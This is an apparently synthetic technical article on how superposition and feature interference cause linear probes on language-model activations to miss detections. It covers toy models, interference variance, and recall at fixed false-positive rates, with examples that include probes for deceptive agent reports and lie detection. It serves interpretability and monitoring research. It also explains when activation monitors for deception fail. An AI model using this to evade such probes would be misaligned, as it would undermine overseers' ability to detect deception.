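# Superposition and feature interference as a cause of missed probe detections

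## Linear probes, missed detections and features that share dimensions

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to find out whether the network represents some property of its input. Probes take little compute and require no change to the network, and they are standard tools for studying language models and, more recently, for monitoring them. But a probe can miss the property in a single input, or perform so badly that researchers wrongly conclude the network doesn't represent the property. One suspected cause is that networks store many properties in the same dimensions, so a probe for one property also picks up others.

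### Activations, features and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand numbers long. This list, called the activation, can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A feature is a property of the input whose value the network stores in the activation, such as whether the text is in French or mentions a dog. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in this space, scaled by the feature's value.

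A linear probe consists of a vector *v* and a constant *b*. Its score for an activation *h* is *v·h* + *b*, where the inner product *v·h* is found by multiplying *v* and *h* entry by entry and adding the results. The name goes back to Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes how they trained linear classifiers on intermediate layers to measure how much task-relevant information each layer made available. The classifiers are linear because a more powerful one may learn the task on its own, and its success would then reveal little about the network.

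To train a probe, a researcher runs inputs with and without the property through the frozen network, saves the activations at one layer, and fits *v* and *b* so that inputs with the property score high. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to detect deceptive reports by AI agents. They replayed transcripts of agents doing everyday tasks through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and fitted a logistic regression to the activations at layer 27. Their probe scores every token the agent wrote and uses the highest score for the whole run.

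The most common measure of a probe is AUC, the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of lie detection, uses AUC because it needs no threshold, but acknowledges that a detector in real use must keep false alarms under a strict limit. A second measure, recall at a fixed false-positive rate, includes such a limit. The researcher chooses the rate, finds the threshold that produces it, and reports the share of positives that score above the threshold. *Did you lie?* (2026), a comparison of lie detectors, sets the thresholds of its activation probes so that they flag 1% of ordinary completions.

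AUC and recall at a fixed false-positive rate can give very different impressions of the same probe. On 37 runs with a falsified report and 295 without, Zhang and colleagues' falsification probe reached an AUC of 0.979. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught only 7 of the 37 falsified runs (18.9%). At 2% it caught 21, and at 5% it caught all 37. These figures somewhat overstate the probe's performance, because the false-positive rate is calculated over single turns and recall over whole runs, and a long honest run offers many chances for a false alarm. The transcripts also came from Gemini models and the activations from GLM, so some of the misses may be due to the change of model.

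### Two kinds of missed detection

A missed detection, or false negative, can happen in two ways. A working probe can score a particular positive below its threshold, as happened to 30 of those 37 runs at the strictest setting. It can also happen when the whole probe performs near chance on a concept that the network does represent, and the researcher concludes that the concept is absent.

The first kind of missed detection causes a monitor to overlook individual cases, and developers can estimate how many from labelled data. The second kind leads to a false claim about the network. For example, a developer might claim that a model has no concept of persons, or no internal signal that correlates with deception, because a set of probes found nothing. No recall figure can correct for this, since nobody knows how well a probe would have scored if the concept had been there.

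Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, describe an auditor who wants to certify that a language model encodes no gender stereotypes. Her probe reaches an AUC of 1.0 on matched pairs of sentences ("He is a doctor", "She is a doctor"). With the same model, the AUC falls to 0.70 on a realistic corpus where about seven sentences in ten contain no demographic marker, and to 0.55, statistically indistinguishable from chance, on a hundred sentences where markers are even rarer. Sentences without a marker carry no information about the label, so they lower the AUC whatever the model encodes. Hai and Li's formula puts the best attainable AUC at about 0.755 when three sentences in ten carry a marker, however sharply the model separates the two classes. They argue that below a certain combination of marker frequency and sample size, a null result should be reported as "underpowered"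 rather than "unbiased".

A poor choice of label can have the same effect. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained probes on a network that had learned from records of the board game Othello. Lee and colleagues report that probes for black against white stones were only 62–75% accurate, whereas probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99% at the fourth layer. The network represented the board from the point of view of the player to move. Neither this case nor the auditor's involves interference between features, so a low score alone doesn't show that interference is the cause.

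*Representation in large language models* (2025) treats the failure of all attempted probes as strong, though defeasible, evidence that the information is missing. According to *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), different probe readings for two inputs prove that the network represents them differently, but equal readings prove nothing unless the probe preserves the whole representation. A linear probe reduces a thousand numbers to one, so it discards nearly all of the representation. The two positions can be reconciled because the first concerns evidence and the second concerns proof. A failed probe is evidence against a feature to the extent that the same probe would have detected the feature had it been present. This can be quantified, and it depends on the feature's strength, its overlap with other features and the sample size.

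Successful probe results also need careful interpretation. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows in a simulation that a linear readout can recover two underlying coordinates almost perfectly from a network with random, untrained weights, once the network is about 100 units wide. A good score shows that a concept is readable, but the concept may still account for little of the activation, and a probe with less data could easily miss such a concept.

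### How one feature disturbs the reading of another

To ask how a stored concept might escape a probe, one first needs a model of storage. The standard choice, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, take from earlier work on toy models, is a sum:

*h* = Σ *f*ᵢ*w*ᵢ

Here *w*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i* and *f*ᵢ is its value on the given input, which is zero if the feature is absent. Most features are sparse, meaning that they are zero on most inputs. A probe for a target feature *t* then produces the reading

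*v·h* = *f*ₜ(*v·w*ₜ) + Σ *f*ⱼ(*v·w*ⱼ), with the sum running over every feature *j* other than *t*.

The first term is the signal. The second is interference, the part of the reading that comes from active features other than the target. Shi and colleagues add a third term for whatever the model of directions leaves out. If all directions have length 1 and a typical active feature has the value 1, the target's value on a positive input is its strength, *a*.

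Suppose two features share a plane, with the target along (1, 0) and a second feature along (−0.6, 0.8). The natural probe uses the target's own direction, *v* = (1, 0), with a threshold of 0.5. When only the target is active, the reading is 1. When both features are active, the activation is (0.4, 0.8) and the reading drops to 0.4. The probe misses the target because the second feature overlaps it negatively and subtracts 0.6 from the score. A feature with positive overlap raises the reading instead and can cause a false alarm when the target is absent.

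With only two features, the probe can avoid this interference by using a vector that differs from the target feature's direction. It has to give 1 on the target and 0 on the other feature, as *v* = (1, 0.75) does. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives a similar example, in which two suitably tilted probes perfectly read a "cat" and a "happy" feature whose directions are not at right angles. Interference depends on the overlap between one feature's probe vector and the other feature's direction, so overlap between the two feature directions is harmless as long as the probe can tilt away from it.

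A third feature removes the remedy. Put it along (0.6, 0.8), and the readings are as follows.

| Active features | Activation | Reading with *v* = (1, 0) | Reading with *v* = (1, 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Second | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| Target and second | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Third | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The tilted probe, which fixed the missed detection, now gives the third feature alone a higher score than the target alone. No other choice of *v* removes the problem, because a vector in a plane cannot be perpendicular to two different directions and still respond to the target.

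So far we have assumed that whoever constructs the probe vector knows all the directions. In practice, the vector is learned from a finite set of labelled examples. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out that a direction recovered this way may be contaminated by other factors that happen to co-occur with the concept in the data. Training may therefore fail to find a clean probe vector even if one exists.

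### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, so that feature directions must overlap. A plane has two dimensions, so the plane with three features is a small example, but the plane with two features is not, even though its directions also overlap. Shi and colleagues also require that a single decoder be able to recover the features' values to a stated accuracy, because directions can overlap so much that the values can't be recovered.

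Superposition implies polysemantic neurons, which are single neurons that respond to several unrelated things, but a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Writers often treat the two as the same. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports a polysemantic neuron that fires for both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Superposition implies such neurons because if a layer responds to many more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one. To show that polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition, Shi and colleagues start with two features that each occupy one neuron and rotate both directions by 45°. Each neuron then responds to both features at about 0.71 of their strength, but the directions are still at right angles and no information is lost.

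A linear probe can read along any direction, so rotating the features doesn't reduce its accuracy. The presence of many polysemantic neurons in a layer is therefore not evidence that interference caused a probe to fail. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, the sum of three polysemantic neurons separated the phrase "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens observed.

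Garg and colleagues also distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility, which researchers often conflate. Linear representation means that the activation is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by its feature's value. Linear accessibility means that a linear probe can recover a feature's value from that sum to within a stated error. They prove that this stronger property requires a wider layer.

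Shi and colleagues give the smallest example of the gap. Two independent features, each either present or absent, share a single dimension with opposite signs, so that *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. The best linear probe accounts for half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are. A decoder that sets negative values to zero recovers both almost perfectly when both are rare. They correctly conclude that a low linear-probe score need not imply absence, but the choice of score matters. If each feature occurs on 1% of inputs, ranking the inputs by *h* gives an AUC of about 0.995 for the first feature, because nearly all inputs that contain it score 1 and all the others score 0 or −1. A linear probe can therefore be very good at detecting a feature's presence even when it is poor at measuring the feature's value. Interference ruins detection as well only if it mixes positives and negatives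 in the ranking, and one rare competing feature is not enough to do that.

### The running example

A hundred competitors at once might. Imagine a model whose activations have 1,000 dimensions. On every input 100 features other than the target are active, each with strength 1 and each along its own random direction of length 1. They come from a much larger stock and change from one input to the next, so the layer stores more features than it has dimensions. The target has strength 0.3. A positive input has the activation

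*h* = 0.3*w*ₜ + (the sum of 100 random directions)

and a negative input has the second part only. That second part has a typical length of 10, so the presence of the target moves the activation by about 3% of its length.

Someone who knows *w*ₜ exactly has only interference to deal with when detecting the target, while someone who has a set of labelled examples, perhaps with a few dozen positives, must also estimate the direction first. The figures are assumptions, and they are favourable in some respects. In a trained network, features differ in strength, related features tend to occur together, and activations often vary far more along a few dominant directions than along the rest.

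## What toy models predict about which features are stored and how

The running example assumes that a network has stored a weak target among many overlapping features. To test whether training produces that kind of storage, researchers use toy models, which are networks small enough that one can read every feature direction off the weights. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, but researchers choose the features in a toy model, so they know which ones the network has dropped, which ones share dimensions, and what a probe should find.

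### Sparse features in a narrow layer

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a network to pass a long list of feature values through a narrow layer and then rebuild the list. Each of the *n* values is zero with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal chance. A matrix *W*, whose columns are the feature directions, turns the list *f* into an activation *h* = *Wf* with only *m* dimensions, where *m* is smaller than *n*. The network's output is

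*f*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wf* + *b*)

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and *b* holds one constant per feature. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to reduce the loss

*L* = Σ *I*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *f*′ᵢ)², summed over all features and inputs.

The importance *I*ᵢ is a weight that the researchers choose. It stands for how much the network's task depends on feature *i*.

For a single feature, the output is

*f*′ᵢ = ReLU(|*w*ᵢ|²*f*ᵢ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*w*ᵢ·*w*ⱼ) + *b*ᵢ), with the sum running over every feature *j* other than *i*.

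The expression inside the brackets is a linear probe that uses the feature's own direction as its vector. The toy model therefore shows how training arranges features when probes of this kind, each followed by a ReLU, must recover them.

Without the ReLU, the best network stores the *m* most important features at right angles and drops the rest, however sparse they are, because storing another feature would add more error through interference than it would remove. The ReLU changes this by turning negative readings for absent features into zero, the correct value. Adding a slightly negative constant can also remove small positive readings, though it removes some signal too. Most of the remaining errors come from inputs with several active features, which become rarer as features become sparser.

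Elhage and colleagues trained one such network with 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was active on every input, the network stored only the five most important ones. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them, starting with the less important ones, which it at first arranged in antipodal pairs (two features with exactly opposite directions).

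A feature can thus have no direction, its own dimension, or a share of a dimension. When an auditor's probe finds nothing, the explanation depends on which of these is true. If the network dropped the feature, the negative result is correct. If the feature has its own dimension, interference cannot be the cause, and the auditor should check the labels or the sample. Interference is a possible cause only if the feature shares a dimension.

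### When a feature gets stored

Elhage and colleagues mapped the three outcomes by training networks with two features and a single dimension. They fixed the importance of one feature at 1 and varied the importance of the other, "extra" feature from 0.1 to 10 along one axis of a phase diagram. They varied how often each feature was active, from every input down to 1% of inputs, along the other axis. The outcomes occupied separate regions with sharp boundaries, and the network stored both features when they were very sparse.

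A short calculation shows why the boundaries are sharp. Let *I* be the extra feature's importance and *p* the share of inputs on which each feature is active, and set the constants to zero. The weights *W* = [1, 0] ignore the extra feature, for an expected loss of *Ip*/3. The weights *W* = [1, −1] store both features in opposite directions. Errors then occur only when both features are active, and each output falls short by the smaller of the two values, so the expected loss is (1 + *I*)*p*²/6. Storing both features gives a lower loss whenever *p* < 2*I*/(1 + *I*). With an importance of 0.1, this means the features must be active on fewer than about 18% of inputs. As *p* rises past this threshold, the best weight for the extra feature jumps from −1 to 0.

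Both features in this diagram become rarer together, so it does not show what happens when only one is rare. Elhage and colleagues also changed the frequency of one feature alone. They started with five equally important features, each active on 5% of inputs, whose directions formed a regular pentagon in a plane. When they made one feature rarer, its neighbours moved towards it. When they made it rarer still, the other four formed two antipodal pairs and the rare feature's vector shrank to zero. Making all features sparser lets a model store more of them, but a feature that is much rarer than its competitors is the first to be dropped. A concept that seldom occurs in training text and contributes little to predicting that text may therefore not be stored at all, leaving nothing for a probe to find.

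### How much of a dimension a feature gets

Elhage and colleagues measured sharing with a quantity they call the dimensionality of a feature:

*D*ᵢ = |*w*ᵢ|² / Σ (*ŵ*ᵢ·*w*ⱼ)²

Here *ŵ*ᵢ is the feature's direction rescaled to length 1, and the sum covers every feature, including *i*. A feature with its own dimension scores 1. A member of an antipodal pair scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and one of three features spaced at 120° in a plane scores 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at a few such fractions, each corresponding to a regular shape: tetrahedra at 3/4, triangles at 2/3, antipodal pairs at 1/2 and pentagons at 2/5.

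These shapes tended to occupy separate sets of dimensions at right angles to one another. In such an arrangement, a few features interfere strongly with a given feature and the rest don't interfere with it at all. The running example instead assumes a hundred active features that each overlap the target slightly. If 10,000 features of length 1 pointed in random directions in the example's 1,000 dimensions, each would have a dimensionality of about 1/11.

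Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat geometry was partly specific to their model, and later work offers some support. In an informal note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) looked at similar networks whose features were active on only 0.1% of inputs. They saw no clean shapes, only an upper limit on the interference between features. This matters for a probe because a few strong interferers cause occasional large errors, while many faint ones add noise to every reading.

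Dimensionality also does not reflect which features are active together. A feature with a tiny share of a dimension may still be easy to detect if the features that overlap with it are rarely active on the same input.

### Two features in one dimension

The antipodal pair in the earlier example is two present-or-absent features that share one dimension, where *h* is the target feature's value minus its partner's. Each feature is present independently with probability *p*.

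The best linear reconstruction explains only half of the target's variance. The covariance between the target and *h* is *p*(1 − *p*) and the variance of *h* is twice that, so the squared correlation is 1/2 for every value of *p*. Shi and colleagues show that the ReLU readout errs only when both features are present, which happens with probability *p*², so it explains 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*) of the variance. That is 89% if each feature occurs in 10% of inputs and 99% if each occurs in 1%.

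The best linear estimate of the target is *p* + *h*/2. With *p* = 0.01, a probe that uses this estimate as its score and 0.25 as its threshold behaves as follows.

| Present | Share of inputs | *h* | Linear estimate of the target | Probe's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 98.01% | 0 | 0.01 | Absent (correct) |
| Target only | 0.99% | 1 | 0.51 | Present (correct) |
| Partner only | 0.99% | −1 | −0.49 | Absent (correct) |
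| Both | 0.01% | 0 | 0.01 | Absent (missed) |

The estimate is off by about half a unit when exactly one feature is present, but the threshold removes these errors much as the ReLU does. The probe detects 99% of the positives with no false positives.

The misses that do occur depend on which other features are active with the target. If the partner is present in half the positives in a test set, the probe misses half of them. A more powerful probe wouldn't help, because the two features cancel to zero, which is the same activation as an input with neither feature. The triangle has the same weakness. Shi and colleagues point out that three equally active features at 120° add up to zero, so no decoder can tell this input from an empty one.

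Training makes interference between features uncommon on familiar data. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks on features that never occurred together, the networks tended to give them opposing directions. Features that usually occurred together tended to get directions at right angles or, where space was short, close to each other. The toy model thus predicts that the features that usually accompany a concept will seldom cause a probe to miss it. Misses should occur mostly on combinations of features that were rare in training. New combinations are also difficult for other decoders.

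### Where weak features come from

The target in the running example has a strength of 0.3, but the 2022 toy model gives little reason to expect such weak features. Elhage and colleagues found that the squared length of a feature's direction was close to 1 if the network had stored the feature and close to 0 if it hadn't. With limited exceptions, the model predicts that stored features overlap but have full length. One exception is the pentagon, where lengths departed from 1 because the network adjusted them to compensate for its slightly negative constants. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath also calculated that two important features that are both active on many inputs can end up with the same direction and a length of about 0.71 each. A probe could then detect that one of the two was active but not which.

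The toy model predicts that some instances of a feature will be weak. An active feature's value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a feature stored at full length contributes 0.5 on average. On 15% of the inputs where it is active, it contributes less than 0.15, which is 30% of that average. A working probe could miss these positives because the concept is only faintly present, but they don't explain why a probe would fail altogether.

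In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained a larger toy model on features with unequal frequencies, like those of words in natural language. They varied the weight decay, a training term that shrinks the weights. Feature lengths again clustered near 0 and 1. With strong weight decay the network stored roughly as many features as it had dimensions, and with weak decay it stored nearly all the features. To reach the most crowded arrangements, however, they replaced the decay with a term that pushes every length towards 1, so full-length features in those networks are partly a product of the method. Even so, frequent features were more likely to have lengths above 1, which suggests that rare ones are at a disadvantage.

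Networks that have to compute their features instead of copying them provide clearer evidence for weak features. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that when networks learned an easy feature and a more complex one, the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the activations. The researchers suspected that this was because the networks had learned the easy feature earlier, so they trained some networks on the complex feature first. This narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still accounted for more of the variance.

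According to *Representation biases* (2025), a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways that are not linear transformations of one another. It tends to spread the result over more dimensions than it would for a linear feature, so any single direction carries less of it. Networks also favour features that are more common in the training data.

It is therefore plausible to assume a target strength of 0.3 for a concept that is complex, uncommon or learned late, but this assumption doesn't follow from the theory of superposition. Weakness and overlap can each cause a missed detection without the other.

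### Capacity as a budget

Adam Scherlis and colleagues offered a different explanation of why networks share dimensions, based on a quantity they call capacity. According to Shi and colleagues, a feature's capacity is identical to its dimensionality *D*ᵢ. The capacities of all features can't add up to more than the number of dimensions, so the network has to divide a limited total among them. At the best division, shifting a little capacity from one partly stored feature to another wouldn't reduce the loss. If each increase in a feature's capacity reduces the loss by less than the one before, the best division spreads capacity over many features. If each increase reduces the loss by more, each feature gets a full dimension or nothing.

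In their model, which has a quadratic objective, the kurtosis of a feature's distribution determines which of these cases occurs. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the feature, after subtracting its mean, divided by the square of its average squared value. It is high if the feature is usually near its average and occasionally far from it. When kurtosis is above 3, the value for a normal distribution, the most important features get a whole dimension each, moderately important ones get a fraction of a dimension, and the least important ones get none. For a feature that is simply present or absent, kurtosis exceeds 3 if the feature occurs on fewer than about 21% of inputs, and it reaches 98 at 1%. Most concepts that auditors look for would be well above 3.

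This account predicts a more gradual decline than the phase diagram does. As a concept becomes less important to the network's task, the network allocates less and less capacity to it before dropping it entirely, and a probe that uses the concept's own direction would pick up increasing interference from other features. Some concepts would therefore be stored but hard to read, and a failed probe is most misleading for these.

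The quadratic model also tends to put many features into one large block instead of small separate shapes, which is closer to the many small overlaps in the running example. But the calculation describes the best possible arrangement, which training may not reach. Capacity also doesn't translate directly into a probe's accuracy, which depends on which features are active together and how well the probe's direction can be tilted away from them.

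### Correlated features that help one another

Both accounts treat interference mainly as a nuisance. But in real text, features come in groups, and the words that surround a concept are evidence for it. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied this with a toy model trained on word statistics from Wikipedia. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of articles, leaving out common function words, and recorded which ones appeared in each passage. The features are the words themselves, with their natural correlations. They then trained the 2022 network, with its ReLU, to compress and rebuild these lists.

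Words that occur together ended up with similar directions. The months of the year formed a circle in calendar order, and "Christmas" lay near the months it usually appears with. When a passage contained both "December" and "Christmas", the overlap between their directions raised the reading for "Christmas" towards its correct value. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. The ReLU and a negative constant kept the reading at or near zero when the related words appeared without "Christmas".

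The clearest case is "Beatles". In ordinary passages, the network reconstructed this word and the band members' surnames fairly well, explaining more than half of their variance. When the researchers fed in each word alone, the network explained almost none. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles". When fed in alone, "Christmas", a more frequent word, was reconstructed better, but its reading was still only 0.2 instead of the correct 1.

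Weight decay encourages this arrangement because it uses shorter directions. If the network stores 10,000 words at full length and filters out the interference, the squared lengths add up to about 10,000. If it relies entirely on shared structure in 1,000 dimensions, they add up to 1,000, for an average length of about 0.32. Shortening every direction equally wouldn't make any feature weak relative to the others, but Prieto and colleagues report that frequent words such as "Christmas" have long directions, so rarer words presumably have shorter ones. Superposition can therefore produce features that are both weak and overlapping, which it doesn't do in the 2022 model.

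The resulting misses would differ from those of the antipodal pair. A probe along the direction for "Beatles" would get much of its score from the words that usually accompany the name. To avoid false alarms on passages about 1960s pop music that never mention the band, its threshold must be higher than the score that the context alone produces. The probe would then miss a mention of the band in a passage about tax law, because the word itself adds too little to the score. Few positives in a test set of ordinary text are like this, so the probe's recall would look good there. A monitor for rare and disguised behaviour would encounter such positives more often. A trained probe could do somewhat better than one fixed to the word's direction, but only if its training data included enough out-of-context examples to show that the context is unreliable.

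Prieto and colleagues also tested how many words a linear decoder could recover. In a network with 800 dimensions, the decoder explained at least half the variance for the 522 most frequent words. For another 4,073 words, only the network's own nonlinear readout reached that level. As with the antipodal pair, this test measures reconstruction, so a thresholded probe might still detect many of the 4,073 words.

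They also found that related words clustered together even among words the network had barely captured, with less than 30% of their variance explained. A researcher who finds a plausible direction for a concept, surrounded by directions for related concepts, therefore can't assume that the network stores the concept in any detail. A probe for that concept may fail because the network stores little information about it.

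### Evidence from trained language models

Most of the available evidence is about whether language models store features in superposition, which is easier to test than whether superposition makes probes miss those features.

The "social security" neurons reported in 2023 were an early sign of superposition, but polysemantic neurons can also arise without it. According to Shi and colleagues, Lecomte and colleagues found them even in networks wide enough to give each feature its own neuron, because of chance in the initial weights.

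A language model's final matrix uses one direction per token to turn the last activation into a score for every token. With more than 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, the directions must overlap if all of them are used. Liu and colleagues examined four families of open models and concluded that they are strongly superposed, with every token represented. In their toy model, when directions are this crowded, the average squared overlap between two directions, and with it the loss, falls in proportion to 1/*m*, where *m* is the width of the layer. That corresponds to an exponent of 1, and Shi and colleagues report a fitted exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 for the language models.

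The match supports the running example's assumption that overlaps are small and widespread. However, the evidence covers only the output matrix, with tokens as the features, so it doesn't establish how a middle layer stores an abstract concept such as deception. Other mechanisms could also produce a similar exponent.

Olah and colleagues compared weights. If features overlap, some of the connections between them must serve no purpose and arise only from the overlap. In a toy network with 100 features and 20 dimensions, the useful connections matched across two training runs, but the accidental ones did not. Earlier work on a one-layer language model had found a similar pattern. Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat all their claims with low confidence, and a resemblance between two plots is suggestive at best.

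Prieto and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer, the type of network that underlies most language models, to report which words had appeared so far in a text. Its directions formed the same semantic clusters and circle of months. The training task rewards keeping a list of words, so the result shows only that the geometry can arise in a transformer.

The most recent evidence concerns error correction. A network that computes with overlapping features has to correct the interference between them, or errors build up from layer to layer. Shi and colleagues describe theoretical constructions in which layers that compute alternate with layers that correct errors. Such a network should respond more strongly to a change along one feature's direction than to an equally large change along a mixture of two features' directions.

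Researchers have looked for feature-specific error correction in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and in five other open models. They obtained directions for concepts such as wealth, gender and verb tense by averaging the differences between matched prompts. They then pushed activations in an early layer along one direction or a mixture of two, and measured how far they had to push before a late layer changed markedly. They summarised the results as an exponent, which is 2 if a mixture is as effective as a pure direction, after adjusting for each direction's own sensitivity, and higher if the mixture is less effective. In Gemma-2-9B the exponent averaged about 2.4 for the concept directions and between 2.0 and 2.1 for random directions and other controls. It fell steadily towards 2 as the researchers rotated the concept directions towards random ones.

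The language models respond differently to these directions than to arbitrary ones, as error correction requires. But they could have acquired this robustness for other reasons, and the experiment neither counted features nor trained probes to detect them. If error correction is the right explanation, a failed probe is harder to interpret, because later layers would be removing interference nonlinearly, which a linear probe cannot do. The model could then reliably use a concept that a probe at an early layer detects poorly.

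## Calculating how much interference a probe's reading contains

In the running example, the target moves the activation by about 3% of its length. Whether a probe can detect this change depends on how much the other 100 active features disturb the probe's reading. Suppose for now that a researcher knows the target's direction exactly and uses it as the probe vector, so that *v* = *w*ₜ. The reading is then 0.3 plus the interference on a positive input, and only the interference on a negative input.

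### The variance of the interference

Let *d* be the number of dimensions (*m* in the toy models) and *k* the number of other active features. Each of these features adds its overlap *w*ₜ·*w*ⱼ to the reading. If *w*ⱼ points in a random direction, the overlap is as likely to be negative as positive, so it averages zero. Its variance follows from the coordinates of *w*ⱼ along *d* perpendicular axes, the first of which runs along *w*ₜ. The squared coordinates add up to 1 because *w*ⱼ has length 1, and they all have the same average because the direction is random, so each averages 1/*d*. The overlap is the first coordinate and its mean is zero, so its variance is the average of that coordinate's square, 1/*d*.

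The variances of independent overlaps add up, so *k* active features of strength 1 give

variance of the interference = *k*/*d*

*High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) derives the same result and also lets the active features have different values *x*ⱼ, which makes the variance Σ *x*ⱼ²/*d*. Because the values are squared, one feature with value 10 adds as much variance to the reading as 100 features with value 1.

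In the running example, the variance is 100/1,000 = 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.316, so the typical disturbance is slightly larger than the target's contribution of 0.3.

In a trained network the directions are fixed, and the interference varies because different inputs activate different features. This barely changes the result. If the network has 10,000 features in random directions and each input activates 100 of them at random, the variance across inputs is about 0.099.

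### From variance to missed detections

A sum of 100 small independent overlaps closely follows a normal distribution. The readings on positives and negatives therefore form two bell curves of equal width, with centres 0.3 apart. Dividing this distance by the standard deviation gives the separation between them:

separation = *a*/√(*k*/*d*) = *a*√(*d*/*k*)

For the running example it is 0.3/0.316 = 0.95.

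The AUC and the recall both follow from the separation. Let Φ(*x*) be the share of a normal distribution that lies below *x* standard deviations above its mean. A review of diagnostic tests in medicine, *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, gives a formula for the AUC of two normal distributions. With equal variances it becomes

AUC = Φ(separation/√2)

The √2 appears because the AUC compares two random readings, each with its own interference. The running example has an AUC of Φ(0.67), or about 0.75.

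For recall, the researcher first sets the threshold. Only 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean, so a false-positive rate of 1% requires a threshold of 2.33 × 0.316 = 0.74. The average positive scores 0.3. To reach the threshold, a positive needs at least 0.44 of favourable interference, which is 1.38 standard deviations, and only about 8% of positives get it. The probe misses the other 92%. Even in the positives that it catches, interference contributes more to the score than the target does. *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images* gives the general formula:

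recall = Φ(Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate) + separation)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. The table shows the results of both formulas for targets of different strengths, all with 100 other active features and 1,000 dimensions.

| Target strength | Separation | AUC | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 2% |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 0.87 | 23% |
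| 1 | 3.16 | 0.99 | 80% |
| 1.5 | 4.74 | above 0.999 | 99% |

These figures are calculated from an assumed model, not measured in a language model. They suggest that interference can easily make a working probe miss most of its positives under a strict limit on false alarms, but that interference alone cannot as easily make the probe look useless. An AUC of 0.75 is well above chance, and with a target of strength 0.3 it would fall to 0.55 only if about 2,850 other features were active. If a probe for such a target performs at chance, the more likely explanations are that the target is weaker than assumed or that the researcher has learned its direction badly from too few examples.

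### What the calculation assumes

The calculation treats the other features' directions as random. Training may arrange them to overlap less, but Shi and colleagues give a limit on how much less. For *n* directions of length 1 in *d* dimensions, the squared overlaps over all ordered pairs add up to at least *n*(*n* − *d*)/*d*. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the average squared overlap can't be less than 0.0009, compared with 0.001 for random directions. In the best arrangement, interference for an average feature would have a standard deviation of 0.30 instead of 0.316, and recall for a target of strength 0.3 would rise from 8.4% to 9.2%. A network can still reduce interference for a particular feature by letting others overlap more. It can also assign the largest overlaps to features that rarely occur together, as the toy models did.

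The calculation also assumes that the other features are equally active whether or not the target is present. If features that usually occur with a concept raise the probe's reading for it, as in the "Beatles" network, the probe misses fewer typical positives than the formula predicts.

Real activations may also contain noise or structure that the sum of features leaves out. Vompa includes independent noise, whose variance adds to that of the interference. If this remainder has the same length as the features' combined contribution in the running example and spreads evenly over all dimensions, the variance of the reading doubles to 0.2, the AUC falls to 0.68 and the recall falls to about 5%.

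The normal approximation works when many small overlaps contribute to the reading. It fails for an antipodal pair, where all the interference comes from one other feature. According to the medical review, real data do not follow two exactly normal distributions, especially in small samples.

Nobody can count the active features in a language model, so *k*/*d* is difficult to calculate for a real probe. A researcher who has a candidate direction can instead measure interference and noise together by taking the standard deviation of its readings on negative inputs. Multiplying this by 2.33 gives the approximate threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. A target would need that same strength, in the same units, for the probe to detect half of its positives. The negatives must resemble those in actual use, because unfamiliar text may activate other features. The estimate must also cover all the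 dimensions that vary in practice. If activations vary far more along some directions than others, a probe aligned with those directions has much more interference than *k*/*d* suggests.

### Why only relative strength matters

Scaling up all the activations doesn't make a weak feature easier to read. Multiplying every activation in the running example by 10 raises the target's contribution from 0.3 to 3, but it also raises the standard deviation of the interference to 3.16 and the threshold to 7.4. The same inputs score above the threshold, so the AUC and the recall don't change.

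Many language models rescale each activation to a fixed length in a step called RMSNorm. Vompa points out that this rescaling multiplies the target and the interference by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. The factor differs between inputs, which could in principle change how they rank, but activation lengths in the running example vary by only about 2%, so the ranking hardly changes.

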